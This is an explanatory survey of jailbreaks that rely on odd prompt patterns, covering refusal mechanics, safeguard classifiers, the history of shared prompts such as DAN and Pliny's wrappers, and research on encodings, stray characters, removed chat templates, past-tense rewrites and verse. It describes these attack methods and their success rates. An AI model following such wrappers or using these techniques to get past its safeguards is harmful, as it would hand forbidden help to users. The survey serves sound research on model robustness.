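# Jailbreaks that work through strange or unexplained prompt patterns

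## What a strange jailbreak is and what it has to get past

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are plainly attempts at persuasion, such as claiming to be a nurse or setting the question inside a novel. Strange jailbreaks surround a forbidden question with text that has no evident bearing on it, such as rows of ornamental symbols or commands for modes that do not exist, and it is harder to explain why the model then answers. The best-known examples come from a pseudonymous jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator.

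Researchers do not agree on why this works. Any explanation has to start with how a model comes to refuse, which happens in stages, some of them outside the model.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes the basic operation as $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The model picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates refusals the same way, with no special step. A refusal appears when training has made its opening words more likely than the opening words of an answer.

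Those probabilities come mostly from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Commercial developers rarely publish what goes into pretraining, but the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners did so for their Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that it used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. After this stage, a model can continue almost any kind of text, but it has had no systematic training in refusing to.

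Safety training, which teaches a model which requests to refuse, comes after pretraining and uses far less text. It is a small part of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training at about 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model learned to imitate example answers to 2.27 million prompts, of which roughly 90,000 concern safety. Most of the others concern mathematics, science and code.

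A small share of examples may still give broad coverage, because training is meant to make a model generalise from them. Olmo 3 reuses the safety prompts of an earlier open recipe, Tülu 3, and these already include jailbreaks gathered in the wild, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues note in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). It is still unclear how far the model generalises beyond these examples.

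Safety training seems to have had only a shallow effect on older models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured how much the training had changed a model's probabilities at each position in the answer, and found the change concentrated in the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023, opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. If refusal depends mostly on the opening words, anything that disturbs them may stop the model from refusing.

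The model also reads more than what the user types. Software first inserts the message into a chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, added one meaningless character to the end of that template and sent 100 harmful requests to each of eight small open models. The share of answers without a refusal rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. It did not change for Llama 2 and rose from 0% to 3% for Llama 3.

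Their explanation is that, in pretraining text, that character mostly stands alone as a token when a number follows it. The affected models therefore tended to begin a numbered list, which is not how a refusal starts. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot cannot edit the template, and these models are now old. The template also affects refusals more broadly, though. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found across various models that the decision to refuse depends heavily on information the model has gathered at the template's tokens, just before it starts to answer.

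Everything described so far happens inside the model, but some developers also add safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen prompts or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The Anthropic design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to screen the prompt and another to screen the answer as the model wrote it. The second classifier could miss a harmful answer written in code words because it didn't have the prompt that defined them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates each stretch of the answer together with its prompt. In the version they built for real use, a first screen that takes little compute checks the guarded model's internal states on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive check. The whole system flagged 0.05%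 of ordinary traffic.

To a user, a classifier's block and a model's refusal can look identical. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), the most common arrangement is to stop a harmful prompt before it reaches the model and return a fixed refusal message. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public one, has much stronger safeguards. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety. Users experience this as the model turning down reasonable questions, although Anthropic notifies them of a block and sends the request to a different model. A failed jailbreak on Fable 5 may therefore reveal nothing about what the model itself would have done.

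Developers also strengthen the model itself. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the increase to new training techniques.

The distinction affects what counts as a jailbreak. When Pliny posted sensitive-looking answers from Fable 5 in June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

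### Requests, wrappers and success

Most strange jailbreaks have two parts. The request is the forbidden question or task, and the wrapper is the reusable text around it that changes how the model responds. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the request the payload $p$ and the wrapper the exploit $e$, and writes the full prompt as $e \mid p$, the two joined together. Separating them lets researchers estimate how much each contributes to a jailbreak's success, as Chang and colleagues did using a public collection of 1,212 prompts, each of which puts one of 300 requests inside one of 91 wrappers.

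Some jailbreaks resist this treatment, because respelling a request changes the request and adds nothing around it. The notation in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) is loose enough to cover them:

$$P_{\text{j}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$$

Here $P_{\text{harm}}$ is a prompt the model would normally refuse, $\mathcal{T}$ is any transformation of it, and $P_{\text{j}}$ is the jailbreak. The attempt succeeds if a judge finds that the model's answer fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge does not see $P_{\text{j}}$, which may look nothing like $P_{\text{harm}}$.

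The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that a jailbreak gets answered, and it depends on how answers are judged. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without stock refusal phrases as a success. When they checked 80 answers by hand, the method was right on 74, but they also noticed that some of the characters they added mostly produced gibberish, which would count as a success under this method. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer only if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer. The same wrapper could do well under the looser method and score close to zero under the stricter one. Results also vary by chance, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers to every prompt.

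A universal jailbreak is a wrapper that works for many different forbidden requests. The threshold is a matter of convention. Cunningham and colleagues require a majority of the test questions in a given field, while the research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), requires more than three quarters. By that standard, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and none on Claude Fable 5. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because an attacker can reuse one without further work. They are also the best evidence on strangeness, because a wrapper that works for hundreds of unrelated requests cannot depend on the details of any one of them.

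Prompt injection often looks like a jailbreak but is a different attack. Usually, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) distinguishes a jailbreak, which attacks the model's own safety training, from an injection, which overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Making a translation tool write code is an injection, even if the code itself is allowed. A persona prompt typed directly into a model with no other instructions can be a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is nothing to override.

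The same odd material appears in both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so a prompt's appearance is a poor guide to which kind of attack it is. *SoK: PIAtlas* lists personas and meaningless sequences among the building blocks of injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Zico Kolter, co-founder of the safety company Gray Swan, has warned of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

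### Four kinds of strangeness

Published taxonomies tend to sort jailbreaks by mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), for example, sorts them into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and encoding. It is safer to sort strange prompts by appearance, because the mechanism behind them is in dispute.

The most visible kind is ornamental layout, such as dividers made of repeated symbols, decorative headings, or a demand for an elaborate answer format. Deleting all of it would not change the underlying request.

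Some jailbreaks alter the text of a request by swapping letters for lookalikes, breaking words up or putting the whole request into a code. Anyone can still read a lightly respelled request. Heavy encoding makes the request unreadable until it is decoded, which a capable model can often do.

Some jailbreaks use invented commands or personas to imitate authority. The prompt invokes a special mode that does not exist, or describes a character to whom no rules apply. Kumari's *Explained* gives the example of DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which is meant to make ChatGPT ignore its rules. Such prompts are old by the field's standards. Piet and colleagues report that on 9 June 2023, the most popular entry on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on wrappers, was one that supposedly switched on a developer mode.

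Meaningless strings usually come from a computer search. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these token-level attacks, in which an algorithm repeatedly changes individual tokens to suppress refusals, from prompt-level attacks, which use readable text written by people or other language models. The token-level search doesn't favor real words, so it often produces nonsense.

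Real prompts mix these freely. A single wrapper may have a border, a persona and a respelled request, so if it works, we can't tell from that alone which of them mattered.

### The puzzle and the questions inside it

If a user falsely claims to be a toxicologist, a model that answers makes an understandable mistake, because the claim might justify an answer if it were true. A row of symbols gives the model no such reason to answer. The request often remains readable among the symbols, yet the answer changes. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the surface of the prompt moves the model away from refusing while the harmful intent stays the same. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) tested this by comparing attacks with plainer versions of the same meaning,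 such as a translated request with its untranslated counterpart, and found that the difference in form alone produced different safety outcomes.

People who ask why strange prompts work are often asking three questions at once, one of which is why the model answers. Lin and colleagues' experiment addresses only that question, because they ran open models with no classifier around them.

Another question is why the classifier does not fire, and some of the strangeness is there to keep it from firing. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a request in harmless-looking fragments through a larger text and had the model reassemble it. The result looks bizarre to a human reader, but the scattering was meant to get the request past a filter on the prompt. It explains little about why the model complied once it had reassembled the request. If a system has both a classifier and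 a model trained to refuse, a prompt has to get past both, and the same part of the prompt may not do both.

People may write prompts in this style even if the style has no effect on the model. For example, someone may keep a border in a prompt because they like it, or because the last prompt that worked had one.

Four explanations of the strangeness have serious support. The first is that safety training has not covered unusual text, so a model can understand requests in that form that it hasn't been trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023) named this failure mismatched generalisation. The second is that the prompt separates recognising harm from refusing. On this account, the model still registers the request as harmful, but its internal states no longer move along the "refusal direction", along which refused and answered requests differ. The third is that the prompt calls up a character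 that does not refuse, one of the many voices the model learned from its pretraining text. The fourth is that much of the strangeness is accidental, because people try many odd prompts, keep the ones that happen to work on a particular model, and pass them on with the useless parts included.

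## How strange prompts are found, copied and passed on

Whether useless parts survive in strange prompts depends a good deal on how people write and share the prompts. Most of this writing and sharing has happened in public, so it is fairly well recorded, though the most thorough count is from 2023.

### From "Do Anything Now" to a voting site

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began posting screenshots of it breaking its own rules. The most famous wrapper of those first months was the "Do Anything Now" persona, DAN. Its text included several statements that OpenAI's rules did not bind the character. The earliest copy that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found for *Do Anything Now* was posted on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, though DAN may have circulated earlier in places they did not search. A month later, variants had reached other Reddit forums and Discord,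 a chat platform with separate servers that people join by invitation.

The DAN prompt that most resembled the others included an odd points system in which the character lost points whenever it refused a question. Points are worth nothing to a language model, but enough people copied this part that the name for the points is among the ten most distinctive terms in the DAN family.

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up the website JailbreakChat. According to NDTV's *22-Year-Old's 'Jailbreak' Prompts "Unlock Next Level" In ChatGPT*, Albert posted prompts from Reddit and other forums there and added some new ones. Visitors voted on how well each prompt worked on ChatGPT. The site was small, and Shen and colleagues counted 79 prompts on it and found no updates after May 2023. It mattered because it ranked prompts that had been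 scattered across forums, and Piet and colleagues later based their study of jailbreak detectors on its votes.

Each such vote applies to a whole prompt. If a wrapper with a persona, a points system and a fake command gets a hundred votes, those votes promote all three parts, including any that did nothing. Reposts and screenshots, which are how most other prompts spread, also promote the whole prompt.

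Albert also helped start the practice of jailbreaking new models soon after their release. VentureBeat reported that within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023, Albert posted a demonstration on Twitter in which the model gave hacking instructions. Fortune (2023) described Albert, a student, as someone who saw refusals as puzzles. In Gulf News' *Jailbreaking AI Chatbots is tech's new pastime*, Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game.

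### What the counts show

In the largest early measurement, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because the posters had tagged them that way or posted them in a place meant for jailbreaks, so the count includes them whether or not they worked. Three people then labelled a sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed almost perfectly.

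To trace copying, the researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that were more than 50% similar and ran an algorithm that finds clusters of linked items. A wrapper and its edited copies should end up in the same cluster. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, which the researchers call communities.

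About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters averaged two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further and attract more variants. That is plausible, but fame could produce the same pattern, since people would copy and edit a well-known prompt for longer even if an obscure one worked better. The researchers also found that the newest clusters were not necessarily more effective than older ones.

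Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active user, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites that collect prompts 23 days later on average. From September 2023, these websites accounted for about three quarters of the jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks spread much more slowly. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit because, according to the comments, users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A count of public prompts will miss any that such groups kept private.

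Jailbreaks also grew longer over the year. The average was 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. The growth is consistent with people adding parts and seldom removing any. However, the longest prompts appeared in months when OpenAI had updated ChatGPT, so people may have added some parts because the model had become harder to jailbreak.

Shen and colleagues tested 55 popular wrappers, five from each large cluster, and noticed that parts of a few made ChatGPT refuse requests it would otherwise have fulfilled. ChatGPT wrote a series of campaign emails when asked directly, but declined when the same request was placed inside one wrapper, because the character it was playing had a different purpose.

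As a group, though, the 55 wrappers worked very well on the models of the time, with an average attack success rate of 69% on GPT-3.5 and nearly 100% for the best one. But on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the wrappers had success rates below 10%.

In *PrompTrend*, a more recent count, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from English-language online communities between January and May 2025 and had 198 left after removing near-duplicates. Discord supplied 43% of them and Reddit 31%, with the rest from the code-sharing site GitHub and from security forums. The team did not monitor the prompt-sharing websites that had dominated in late 2023, so Discord's large share doesn't show that jailbreakers had gone back to it. They monitored X (formerly Twitter) but list no prompts from it, which is surprising given how much Pliny posts there.

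Gasmi and colleagues altered each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The most successful alteration, emotional manipulation, worked 4.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a simple letter-substitution code. Only about one in six alterations worked more than 2% of the time on more than one model family.

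The 2.0% and the 69% from 2023 are not directly comparable, because the models are different and some of the 71 alterations may have broken prompts that worked in their original form. Still, a person who copied a prompt from a forum in 2025 and altered it could expect it to fail nearly always, and would have had to try many before finding a working one to post.

### Ordinary users

Few of the people who try jailbreaks post them. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% said they had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, and half of these had done so more than once. Most respondents had never had a refusal. Among those who had, about two thirds tried to get around it.

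Respondents, who could give more than one reason, cited testing the chatbot's limits 129 times, entertainment 121 times and wanting a particular piece of information 120 times. One person was writing a book with the chatbot's help and wanted a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misread an acceptable request.

The survey, from June and July 2024, defines a jailbreak so broadly that rewording a question after a refusal would count, even without a persona or strange symbols. It also measures attempts rather than successes. We therefore can't use it to estimate how many people use strange prompts, but it does show that wanting to get past a refusal is common and usually rather innocent. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most of these attempts.

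### Pliny

Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, started jailbreaking later than Albert. In a May 2024 interview (VentureBeat, 2024), Pliny reported having started about nine months earlier, with no previous jailbreaking experience. The same article dates Pliny's Discord server, BASI, to May 2023, which is before that reported start. Pliny said the server began with a handful of Twitter friends who set each other challenges, such as getting customised versions of ChatGPT to reveal their hidden instructions.

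Pliny became known for announcing jailbreaks on the day a model was released. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and by 2:29 p.m. Pliny had posted a working jailbreak on X. Anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. Pliny also keeps a public library of prompts, and was still announcing jailbreaks in June 2026, when the disputed answers from Claude Fable 5 appeared.

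Pliny gave VentureBeat several motives for jailbreaking. One is a strong dislike of being told no, and the pleasure of beating large companies and their researchers. Another is political, since Pliny wants people to see that guardrails are mostly futile and that developers would do better to remove them. Pliny also argues that jailbreaks unlock harmless uses such as humour and medical or financial analysis, that public testing helps developers fix dangerous flaws, and that freeing AI now makes a later conflict with sentient AI less likely. Thinking guardrails are futile seems at odds with helping to repair them, though a person can hold both views and enjoy the contest.

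By late 2025 Pliny had started working with others. The episode description for *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview with Pliny and a colleague called John V, presents the two as leaders of BT6, a group of 28 hackers who say they work for defensive purposes and favour open-source AI security.

### How jailbreakers work

The best account of how people attack models is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which draws on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The researchers began with the most active posters in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees' employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm. Many shared their screens and attacked a model during the call, so the researchers could watch them work.

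The interviewees had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, while others preferred alchemy, scrying or spellcasting. One rejected the idea that jailbreakers have a toolbox, because people know what a tool does, and thought of the techniques as a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents. Inie and colleagues use the term "alchemist mindset" for this attitude of mixing things to see what happens, without knowing why they might work.

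One interviewee said that calling the models demons and the prompts spells was a joke that had developed in group chats. It was useful, the interviewee explained, because it reminded people that they did not understand what they were doing, and a confident technical explanation might have hidden that.

Most attacks took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. One interviewee described slipping, unplanned, into a kind of trance of trial and error for an hour or two. People relied on intuition about what a model would accept, and changed their approach as they went. If an answer was bad, they might reword the prompt, start a new conversation or just regenerate the answer.

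Most kept no organised record of their prompts or the answers, and many felt a little guilty about it. They relied on phone notes, long discussion threads and memory. This makes it hard to tell why a prompt worked. Suppose someone adds a border and a new persona to a failed prompt, and the next attempt works. The cause may be the border, the persona or luck. Finding out would mean removing one part at a time and running each version repeatedly. Someone who only wants an amusing answer has no reason to do this, because the prompt already works.

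Some interviewees did work from a theory or a plan. One wrote to models in the formal style of a professor setting an assignment, reasoning that careless questions on the internet tend to get careless answers. Another laid out tests in a grid, with kinds of attack along one side and groups of people the model might show bias about along the other. But a member of one company's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, said they had started with an academic framework and then gone back to doing what everyone on Twitter was doing.

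Copying was normal and mostly friendly. One interviewee said the active group on Twitter was a dozen people at most, who picked up each other's ideas and played with them like improvising actors. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), for which 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks, offers some evidence from outside that circle. Inie and colleagues summarise the attempts as falling into three broad kinds, one of which was writing something that resembled an existing jailbreak. People without technical training could succeed, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher did so more often.

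In 2024, Pliny described a similar but slightly more orderly method. Pliny first checks whether a new model will role-play, how it writes poems and songs, and whether it can translate or decode text. These checks identify abilities that a wrapper might use. Beyond that, Pliny credits creativity, practice, watching for patterns and strong intuition, but doesn't mention taking a successful prompt apart to see which pieces it needs.

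Pliny also told VentureBeat that no jailbreak of theirs had ever been fully patched, as far as they knew. When people complained that one had stopped working, Pliny said, retrying it a few times or changing a couple of words would get it working again. Shen and colleagues found something similar after OpenAI's November 2023 update. They took the most effective wrappers, which still worked 48% of the time, and changed one word in ten. The success rate rose to 86%. If small changes have such large effects, a jailbreaker can keep an old prompt working for a long time by adjusting it, without knowing why any version works.

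### What the ornament does for people

Pliny's GPT-4o prompt included a divider that spelled out Pliny's name and the word "love" among punctuation marks, and told the model to print the divider in its answer. Whatever effect this had on the model, it was useful to Pliny because every screenshot of a successful answer carried Pliny's name.

A name in the divider is an effective signature because people who copy the prompt without knowing how it works can't be sure that the divider is useless. Leaving it in has no downside, so cautious people keep it and copy the name along with the prompt.

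Credit mattered to the people Inie and colleagues interviewed, most of whom worked on jailbreaks in their own time. Many mentioned the social rewards of contributing something valuable to the discussion or getting attention online. One had posted a ChatGPT parody that about 100,000 people saw. They were also careful about authorship, and an interviewee who had published a popular collection of jailbreaks insisted that most of them were other people's work. Because the community relies on screenshots to share results, a mark inside the answer is one of the few ways to show whose prompt produced it.

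Strange formatting also shows that the writer belongs to the jailbreaking community. The full name of Pliny's server replaces a letter with a digit, an old hacker habit, and the GPT-4o prompt included an instruction to answer in the same kind of spelling. Pliny has described the server's aim as raising a group of wise "AI incantors". The phrase echoes the magic talk of 2022 and is probably about as serious. One interviewee, a former improv performer, found part of the fun in publishing the results and playing with the people who responded, and a plain prompt would make a poorer performance even if it worked equally well.

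The ornament may still have a technical effect. The altered spelling in Pliny's prompt, for example, marks membership in the group, and it might also help an answer get past a filter that looks for ordinary words. But because people have other reasons to keep decorating prompts, an ornament's repeated appearance in successful jailbreaks is weak evidence that the model responds to it.

### Contests, paid work and bans

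Developers have treated jailbreakers partly as a nuisance and partly as a source of cheap expertise. Inie and colleagues report that the collections and Twitter accounts of a few very active people quickly became a resource for companies, which urgently needed staff who could attack their models. Some interviewees hoped to be hired. When asked about motives, one said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

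By May 2024, Pliny was doing contract work, including some paid testing of models. Pliny told VentureBeat that AI companies had been in touch and were impressed, though Pliny is the only source for this. Up to that point, Pliny had received a fair number of warnings from AI companies but no bans, and believed that most of them saw public jailbreaking as a service.

Contests give jailbreakers a fixed target, which changes what they produce. At nearly every level of HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition in 2023, the goal was to make a model print one particular taunt. Inie and colleagues ask whether this shaped the entrants' strategies, and it very likely did. A prompt that works well for making a model print a set phrase may be useless for getting a detailed answer to a forbidden question, so winning entries may not be representative of jailbreaks in general.

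Some people don't want to take part on a company's terms. According to Latent Space's description, Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic, and BT6 is obsessed with "radical transparency". Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, often require them to keep the details private, at least for a while. That would be awkward for people whose reputation depends on posting prompts right away.

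Researchers who report jailbreaks privately don't always get much of a reply either. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT. When they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report, although FlowGPT's security team was looking into the prompts on its site. Gasmi and colleagues planned to alert developers to any prompt that scored 80 or more on their 100-point risk scale, but the highest score was 47.

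## The view that safety training has not covered unusual text

People find most strange prompts by trial and error, but the prompts may still work for a common reason. The best-known proposed explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which a model learns to read more forms of text than its safety training covers. If a harmful request is written in a form that safety training missed, the model answers it, because it answers requests by default.

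Two sets make the idea more precise. Let $C$ be the forms of text in which a model can understand a request, and $R$ the forms in which it has learned to refuse harmful ones. On this view, jailbreaks come from

$$C \setminus R,$$

the forms that the model understands but does not refuse in. Pretraining builds $C$, and the much smaller safety training builds $R$. A form outside $C$ is no use to an attacker, because the model cannot follow the request at all.

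### The account in *Jailbroken*

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed this view in *Jailbroken*, along with a second cause of jailbreaks, which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but the text wrapped around a harmful request can make them conflict. For instance, it might include an instruction to begin the answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows the instruction because it is harmless in itself. A refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation, based on the model's pretraining text.

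To check this, the researchers changed the details of such wrappers. GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests with the cheerful opening, but only 6% with a plain greeting in its place. A wrapper that banned the usual refusal words worked 25% of the time, and one with the rules reversed never worked. The effect therefore depended on what the instructions meant, not just on the presence of extra text.

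"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" uses Base64 as its main example of mismatched generalisation. This common encoding turns a sentence into letters and digits that people can't read at sight. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural.

In spring 2023 the researchers tried 30 methods, including a control that sent the plain request, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and sorted the answers by hand into refusals, harmful answers and unclear cases. When both the request and the answer were in the encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of requests and Claude 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for plain requests. Adding instructions about how to answer raised the best rates to 94% and 84%. For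 each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model.

The encoding worked much less often, 9% of the time, when only the request was encoded and GPT-4 could answer in ordinary English. If the model had never learned to refuse encoded requests, encoding the request should have been enough. In one example, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded request in English and then refused it. So the answer may also need to be in the unfamiliar form, since a model that translates the request back into familiar text can then refuse it as it normally would.

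Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt could not see what OpenAI and Anthropic had used for safety training, and acknowledged that their evidence was indirect. Later researchers have tested the view by making much smaller changes to a prompt.

### A stray character and a missing template

The smallest change is the single character that Lin and colleagues added after the chat template. They discovered its effect through an error in another experiment, and larger models were affected too. Qwen2-72B went from answering none of 100 harmful requests to answering 37, counting any response without a refusal phrase as an answer. The same character had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a different one raised its answer rate from 0% to 33%.

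This text is unusual because the added character stands alone as a token. The request is in plain English and the character is extremely common, but tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens, nearly always merge it with the word that follows. In 10,000 samples of web text, when the character did stand alone, a number came next at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenisers tested.

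The researchers' explanation, based on that pattern, is that the character prompts a numbered list. The results only partly support this. Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna switched to opening with a number in 82% to 98% of their answers. Other affected models did not, but the researchers recorded only the first token, so they may have missed lists that start with a space.

Their training experiment is better evidence. When they trained Vicuna on 1,000 general instructions with the stray character placed before each answer, the attack success rate was 23%, compared with 99% when the training examples lacked the character. The examples were not refusals, so the model seems to have needed practice answering after the character more than new training about harm. Attacks using other punctuation marks still worked on the retrained model, as the view would predict if training covers only forms close to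 its examples.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, changed the template itself. They sent 520 harmful requests to eight models and graded the answers by looking for refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. When they removed the template's markers, the attack success rate for Llama 3 rose from 1.1% to 65.4% by the phrase method and from 0% to 50% by Llama Guard 2. The gap between the two methods was often wider. For Vicuna without the markers, the rate was 90.6% by the phrase method and 40.4% by Llama Guard 2.

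When the researchers replaced Llama 3's template with one from OpenAI, its rate stayed at about 1% or lower. This is evidence against a narrow version of the view, in which a model refuses only in the exact format of its training. Llama 3 evidently still refused in another company's format, as long as something marked the text as a conversation. Without any markers, it may have gone back to continuing text as it did in pretraining.

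Training on altered templates nearly removed the weakness in Vicuna, though the model's score on a test of general conversation fell from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10. Jiang and colleagues tested the model on the same kinds of alteration they had trained it on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new kinds.

### The past tense

Any user can change the grammar of a question. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They allowed 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack on that request as successful if any rewrite got a harmful answer.

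With GPT-4 as the grader, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Llama 3 70B, a stricter grader, the rates after rewriting were 65% and 25%. Some of the increase came from making multiple attempts, but a single rewrite worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time.

The past tense is very common in ordinary text, so if this view is right, "unusual" must mean rare among the training examples of refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that safety training in English carries over fairly well to other languages, even though translating a request changes the text far more than changing its tense does. They suggest, without having tested it, that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to distinguish between tenses.

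Putting a request in the past tense also changes its meaning. A question about the past could come from a historian, so a model might reasonably treat it as less dangerous. Rewriting the requests in the future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fits the idea that models treat historical questions as less dangerous, but it would also fit if the training data contained more harmful requests about the future than about the past. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

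To see whether training would close the gap, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of harmless questions on similar topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals in the mix, it refused only 6% of the harmless questions, but past-tense requests still succeeded 24% of the time.

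### Verse

Late in 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues ran a much larger test on more recent models (*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*). They wrote 20 poems that each ended in a harmful instruction and sent them once to 25 models. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20 poems, while GPT-5 nano gave none.

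The researchers also had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test as verse, which allowed a direct comparison with prose. The table shows the share of requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over each developer's models.

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6% | 62% |
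| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% |

Three of the tested models graded the answers by majority vote. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse. People checked 600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the grades. Outsiders could not check the poems because the researchers withheld them for safety. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* criticised that decision.

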